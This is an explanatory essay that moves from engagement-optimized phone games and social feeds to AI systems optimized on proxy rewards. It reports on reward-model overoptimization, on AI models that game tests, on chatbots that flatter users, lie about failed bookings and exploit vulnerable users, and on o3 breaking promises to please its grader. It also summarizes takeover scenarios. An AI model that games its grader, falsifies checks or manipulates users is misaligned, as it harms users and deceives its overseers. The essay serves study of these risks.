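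Critics use "compulsion" to describe an outcome that people dislike but that still makes them want to continue. That description also fits a tennis player who loses a close match and asks for another. On a slot machine, two cherries and a lemon don't help predict the next spin, so any encouragement the gambler takes from them is an illusion. A puzzle player who fails by one move has some reason to think she will succeed next time, although the sweets fall at random.

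The experiment also measured urges to play, not how long people played. In slot-machine research, stronger urges do not always lead to longer play. Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019, then ran their own experiments with pigeons and people, and found that near misses did not make either group persist longer. Near misses remain a plausible reason for some late nights, but this evidence does not support the strong effect that critics often attribute to them.

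### Who pays

Most players of free phone games spend nothing on them. Swrve, a marketing firm that handled data for many such games, reported in 2014 that 0.15% of players, or about one in 670, accounted for half of the money spent in a month. That figure is old, and the share varies from game to game. The industry still calls its biggest spenders whales.

In 2021, James Close and colleagues analyzed survey data from 7,767 people who bought loot boxes. The top 5%, who spent more than $100 a month, accounted for about half of the spending. They didn't earn noticeably more than other buyers, although companies sometimes suggest that these "whales" are rich people enjoying an expensive hobby. Almost a third of them met the usual criterion for problem gambling. This doesn't show that loot boxes cause gambling problems, since people who already gamble too much may be drawn to anything that resembles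 gambling. Either way, a good part of the revenue comes from people who have trouble controlling what they spend on games of chance.

Someone who plays a free puzzle for ten minutes on a train and never pays is therefore having fun partly at the expense of people like these, though her play may be perfectly real. The same is probably true of the nurse on the bus, whose case seemed to favour the defenders of these products.

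### Studies that use recorded play time

Players are bad at estimating how long they play, so researchers have asked game companies for records of play time. In 2021 Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski matched such records with surveys of 3,274 people who played *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a gentle game about life on an island, or *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, a cartoonish shooter. People who had played more felt slightly better. Happier people may have had more time for games, so in a 2022 paper the team followed 38,935 players of seven games over six weeks. They found almost no effect of play time on well-being, or of well-being on play time. Well-being was more closely related to why people played. Those who played because they wanted to felt better, and those who felt they had to play felt worse.

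During the pandemic, Japanese shops ran short of the Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 and drew lots to decide who could buy one. Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues (2024) used these lotteries as a natural experiment, comparing similar people who did and didn't get a console in surveys with 97,602 respondents. Owning one improved mental well-being by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, depending on the console and the measure. Even the low end is more than the average gain from giving up Facebook. Some of the benefit may be specific to 2020 to 2022, when people in Japan had fewer other ways to spend an evening.

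These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that video games in general are a counterfeit of play, but they are much weaker evidence about the games critics have in mind. Almost all the games in the studies run on consoles or computers, and people buy many of them outright, so the maker gains little if a customer plays for an extra month. None of the seven games in the 2022 paper is a phone puzzle with lives and timers. One of them, *Apex Legends*, is free and sells random prizes, but it's a difficult team shooter that people play with friends. The players had also answered an emailed invitation, which someone ashamed of their habit might well ignore.

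The most similar game in kind is *PowerWash Simulator*, an easy, repetitive and hard-to-fail game in which people hose dirt off vans and playgrounds. Vuorre and colleagues used a special version to ask 8,695 players about their mood as they played, and reported in 2024 that around 72% of players probably felt better during a session than at its start. The improvement was small and the study had no comparison group, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a game has to be difficult to be good for people. Players buy *PowerWash Simulator* once, and it has no timers or offers to buy something after failing. If easy games are fine in that form, critics of the phone versions should object to the compulsion and the selling rather than the easiness. Bogost, who had made an exception for Solitaire, would presumably agree, and so would Mullally, at least in part. In *Wasting Time*, Mullally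 contrasts the complaint that idle games waste time with a Marxist tradition that values free time because it produces nothing.

As with social media, an average could also hide serious harm to a few people, even in a study of the right games. If heavy spenders made up 0.15% of a sample of 38,935 players, there would be about 58 of them. If playing lowered the well-being of each by a full standard deviation, a severe effect, the average for the whole sample would fall by 0.0015 standard deviations, far too little to detect. Those 58 people would also supply half the game's revenue, so a firm that chose features by revenue would be adjusting the game largely to their responses.

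## What the cases predict for more capable optimizers

A games company that adjusts its product to its heaviest spenders can test only the features its staff think of. A more capable optimizer could test far more, which is why some people treat follower counts, streaks and loot boxes as early warnings about AI. They accept premise 5, that more capable optimizers working on the same sort of stand-ins will produce hollow versions more thoroughly.

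Some people who make this prediction mean only that the stand-in will rise faster than the good, which could be harmless if both are rising. Others mean that more optimization will eventually reduce the good, perhaps below its starting level. All of these claims assume that the target stays fixed. People who make them also tend to use "more capable" both for the same system pushing harder on its target and for a cleverer system, without distinguishing the two.

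### Twenty-five free hours

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of the prediction in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a target that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up a limited resource. If the robot's work ever settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the target will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to gain a little more of an attribute in the target.

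For example, suppose a woman has 25 free hours a week to split between a video feed and her friends. She benefits from both, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. Let the value of her week be √(hours on the feed) + 2√(hours with friends), and suppose the company that runs the feed tries to maximize her hours on it.

| Hours on the feed | Hours with friends | Value of her week |
|---|---|---|
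| 0 | 25 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 16 | 11.0 |
| 16 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 5.0 |

The first five hours do her good, so the company's early results make the target look sensible. After that, each extra hour does her more harm than good. At 16 hours she is no better off than without the feed, and at 25 she has lost half the value of her week, while the company's figures have kept improving.

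Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the designers set the system to optimize only two of these, total value rises at first but eventually falls below where it started, whichever two they choose.

Their most alarming result is that a fixed, incomplete target can leave the designer worse off without limit. This can happen only if an attribute missing from the target can fall far enough. Hours with friends can't fall below zero, so the woman's loss stops at half.

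The example also assumes that the feed takes time from her friends. In the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, more of the freed time went to solitary activities or other apps than to friends. Suppose the woman had been spending nine of her 25 hours on television that did nothing for her. If the feed replaced only the television, the value of her week would rise from 8 to 11 and she would spend as much time with her friends as before. But the company's target doesn't depend on where the hours come from, and once the feed has replaced all the television, any further growth has to come from her time with friends.

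Some stand-ins don't compete with the good. A ticket seller that earns a fee only when two friends go to a concert together can't raise its revenue without getting friends to spend an evening together. The theorem assumes that increasing one attribute always uses up resources the others need, so it doesn't apply to such a target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot holds constant every attribute missing from the target, any gain on the target is a real gain, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The designer can also revise the target regularly, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the example, the company would stop rewarding feed hours once the woman reached five. This produces steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer revises the target.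 The paper's bleak results concern targets that nobody revises, so people who blame a badly chosen target can cite it just as the critics do.

### When a learned reward stops helping

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to train a reward model, software that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Predicted approval stands in for the qualities that make an answer worth having, such as being true or useful.

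In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized chatbots against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

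In the simplest method, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the best. The gold reward then follows the formula

gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold reward |
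|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A reward model choosing among a few answers mostly picks good ones, but with millions to choose from, it increasingly picks answers that score well because of its mistakes. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself by rewarding high-scoring answers, produced a similar rise and fall in answer quality.

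One finding is evidence against a simple version of premise 5. A chatbot five times the size of another gained less from the optimization, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same *d*, and the gap between predicted and actual reward was almost the same. The extent of the optimization mattered much more than the size of the system. But both chatbots were tiny by current standards, and neither could plan how to mislead its judge.

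The gold reward also came from a model, so the curve shows one model's scores diverging from another's. Later research has found the same pattern elsewhere but has not fully removed that limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline with methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

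The most useful refinement accounts for how much feedback a company has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons people have made. This growth is so slow that if a thousand comparisons support a certain gain, doubling that gain takes about a trillion. Their experiments, which again used a large model as the judge, fit the formula well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

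Their rule for when to stop is that the distance a company lets its chatbot move should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this account, optimizing for approval does harm when it goes further than the feedback can support. More feedback lets a company optimize further, but if it makes its optimizer a thousand times stronger, collecting a thousand times as many comparisons won't be enough.

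### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a far more capable system, which knows its environment well and pursues a fixed target that scores only outcomes. In one example, an AI maintains the software for a power grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to prevent damage, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent until there is a catastrophic blackout.

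An incompetent AI would be safe in the same job because it could hardly get a software change accepted. A designer could rule out this particular trick once somebody had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a capable system would have too many others for anyone to list.

They put a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe target must contain. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, divided by the chance that any particular outcome is achievable. They divide by that chance because the designer needs a long list of alternatives in case the first safe outcome is out of reach.

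In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, and the designer would settle for safety half the time. The limit is then about four bits times a billion, or half a gigabyte, which is a modest amount of data. They expect the real figure to be impossibly large because they think describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

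The result depends heavily on the assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. But someone who hears that Anna enjoyed dinner with her friends on Tuesday can make a good guess about whether she will enjoy lunch with them on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that this grouping barely helps because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. They leave two questions to later work: how more realistic kinds of generalization would affect the result, and whether regularly updating the target would prevent catastrophe. They also prove that even a little information about people's preferences can be useful if the optimizer is weak enough.

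### From feeds to powerful AI

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known forecast of this kind. Christiano expects machine learning to make society much better at getting what it can measure and only slightly better at getting what it can't. For example, it is easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to raise the satisfaction they report than to help them live well. In his scenario, people notice the difference and correct it for a while, but as the systems improve, they also get better at influencing the people who do the correcting, until nobody can steer society any longer. This could happen without a sudden disaster, even while measures such as reported satisfaction look excellent.

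In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that a social media algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing its users so that they become more predictable. People with extreme political views click more predictably, he says, so the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. He blames this process for part of the revival of fascism and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would do.

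Yudkowsky used superstimuli to explain why people fall for candy and video games. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares make a different argument, using an imagined chatbot called Mink that its makers train to delight users and keep them paying. Training would give Mink a tangle of preferences that happened to produce delighted users during training. Once it had enough power, Mink might satisfy those preferences better with artificial conversation partners than with people, much as people now satisfy their evolved taste for sweetness with artificial sweeteners. Even if it did want delighted humans, it might keep them captive and make them easy to please.

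In Christiano's argument people are drawn to the superstimulus, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's the AI is drawn to it and no longer pursues even the proxy that its makers chose. Feeds and casual games give much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Christiano, because a feed has no preferences of its own and ranks by exactly the formula that engineers wrote.

### Whether feeds already change their users

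Readers of Russell's book have asked for evidence that algorithms already do what he describes. Changing what a person wants is probably hard, and an algorithm can gain far more by finding videos that suit her existing tastes. For example, it may introduce her to a gardening channel that she then watches every week. That makes her clicks more predictable, but she may have liked gardening all along.

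Whether a more capable system would change its users depends partly on how far ahead it optimizes. The standard ranking formula has no term for how a user will respond next month, so it gives no credit to a post that makes her easier to predict later. An algorithm trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over many months would be rewarded for changing her in ways that led to more clicks. Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications, though it is unclear how far ahead that system optimized. A company could also change users by accident if it tested two rankings and kept the one that happened to shift their tastes in a profitable direction, but a test that lasts a week or two leaves little time for tastes to shift.

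Experiments show that AI can change people's minds when it is told to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with a chatbot were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of one model's effect remained after a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

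The evidence is much weaker for Russell's claim, which is about influence that users don't notice and nobody intended. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side changed people's opinions, but similar conversations without that instruction had no detectable effect, whatever the model's own political leaning.

In the experiment, the model had no detectable influence unless someone told it to persuade. This is some evidence against the view that feeds have profoundly changed their users without their noticing, though a person can use a feed for ten years, far longer than a conversation in an experiment lasts.

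### A dispute over the analogy

Some researchers have proposed using recommender systems as practice for controlling more powerful AI. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that both problems require software to learn from limited feedback what people value, and that feeds would let researchers test their ideas on billions of users. They estimated that people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually to badly aimed recommender systems. The estimate assumes better systems would make the time people spend on them 1% better, and Vendrov stressed that he had very low confidence in such numbers.

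Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted both the harm and the comparison with advanced AI. The post had blamed recommender systems for damaged relationships, reduced mental capacity and political radicalization, but two of its four sources were news articles, and a third was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth found that phones reduce people's mental capacity, but email could be the cause rather than recommender systems. Shah thought the central danger from advanced AI is a system that deliberately makes plans in new situations. He thought recommender systems mostly repeat what worked before.

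Vendrov replied that a growing minority of recommender systems used reinforcement learning and could carry out new and complex sequences of actions. Shah asked how he knew this. Vendrov conceded the point about harm, and in October 2021 he and Nixon added a note to the post saying the evidence was "quite weak and speculative". He still thought some changes, such as ranking posts by what users would endorse after reflection, would do good whether or not feeds were harmful.

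Shah replied that a company might collect thousands of considered judgments and train a reward model on them. With too little data, the model might give high scores to terrible posts unlike any in its training data, such as ones encouraging suicide. Or people's considered judgments might be too moralistic, and the feed would lose everything that was merely fun. Shah doubted that feeds had done much damage, but he accepted that a learned stand-in for people's judgment can go badly wrong. A person can therefore reject the critics' account of social media and still worry about AI for much the same reason as the critics.

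His point about planning has since become more relevant. AI agents now carry out long tasks in unfamiliar settings, so they have the feature he thought feeds lacked. This makes them more worrying than feeds, but it also makes feeds a poorer guide to their behavior. AI systems trained on approval provide better evidence.

### Training AI on approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

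Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, though none measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the next day the company began restoring the old version.

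A feed's designers could have made the same mistake at about the same point, when they had a measure of immediate approval and a few people who vaguely sensed that something was missing. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Trials of AI companions found a similar difference between enjoying fifteen minutes with a companion and feeling less lonely over two weeks. A flatterer is also a good example of a hollow friend, because he praises without the judgment that would make his praise worth having.

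But the flattery was crude enough for people to notice within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for subtler results. They trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users, in four settings:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
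- When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the dangers.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but it learned the new behaviour within a few rounds.

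In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An evaluation that averaged over all users would have missed nearly all of this behavior, just as a study of average well-being would miss the few players who supply half of a phone game's revenue.

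Mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data hardly reduced the harm, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the data helped more, but sometimes left the chatbot with subtler ways of manipulating people.

The vulnerable users in the simulation were easy to identify because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible. Real people don't provide such descriptions, though they may reveal the same thing over months of conversation. The simulated users also rewarded bad behaviour more reliably than most real users would. The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but it can't measure how often this happens in products.

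Training can also produce a hollow version of expertise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose answers, after training on a stand-in reward, were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but didn't commit to a conclusion. The share of answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which explains the whole drop in accuracy. On the few questions it did answer properly, the model was no less accurate than before. It seems to have kept its knowledge of the law but learned that using it didn't increase its reward.

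### Models that aim at the grader

None of these examples requires a model to recognize that it is being graded. A model that did recognize this could pursue high grades in every task, and it would look well behaved whenever the grader rewarded good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

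| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the notable result is the drop to 9%. The model could be honest almost every time, but whether it was honest depended largely on what it thought would earn a reward. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning.

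Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Nobody released these versions of o3, and the tendency grew more on some tasks than on others. The result is still the closest thing to direct support for premise 5 in an AI system, because more of the same training made the model follow the stand-in more closely at the expense of what its developers wanted. A ranking formula favours comments because somebody gave them a large weight, but the late version of o3 adjusted its behaviour to whatever it estimated the weights to be, which no feed or game can do.

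### Leaving, changing the target and understanding the good

People can stop using a bad product, which limits the harm it does. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, a user abandons an app once she would be better off without it, and when some companion apps pressured departing users to stay, people became more inclined to quit. But leaving can still hurt a user when everyone else stays, as it can for students who would prefer a campus without TikTok. With AI, leaving also requires knowing that something is wrong. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, but a customer whose chatbot lies about a failed booking finds out only at the airport. If an AI runs a power grid badly, the people who depend on the grid can't simply stop using it.

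Companies can also change the target. OpenAI did so within days, while Facebook took three years to revise its formula for meaningful interactions, partly because its managers wouldn't accept a large drop in the metric. The flattery by OpenAI's model was embarrassing and easy to reverse. If it had been profitable and hard to notice, the company would have had less reason to hurry. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires reviews to keep pace with the optimizer, so a fixed review schedule becomes less adequate as systems work faster.

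Changing the target may also achieve less with AI than it does with a feed. When engineers change a feed's weights, the ranking changes completely. A model that has learned to seek high scores could work out what a new grader rewards without pursuing the grader's intended purpose any more than before, and it might then behave very well only while it is being graded.

The most hopeful difference is that capable models understand far more about friendship and play than a like count can measure. A language model can explain why a friend might tell someone an unwelcome truth, and models given a few sentences of instruction have reordered video feeds to show less extreme material. But training may not reward a good that the model understands. OpenAI already had written guidelines for its models that discouraged flattery when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings. The late version of o3 broke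 its promise even when it acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with what its developers wanted.

A company could put that understanding into the grader instead, and score each answer by whether a considerate friend would have given it. Such a grader would be much harder to exploit than a thumbs-up button. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models allowed chatbots to improve further before the gold reward began to fall. The company would not be able to tell from the grader's scores when it had reached that point, because they would keep rising past it. It would have to check against something outside the training, for instance by asking people six months later whether the advice had turned out well.
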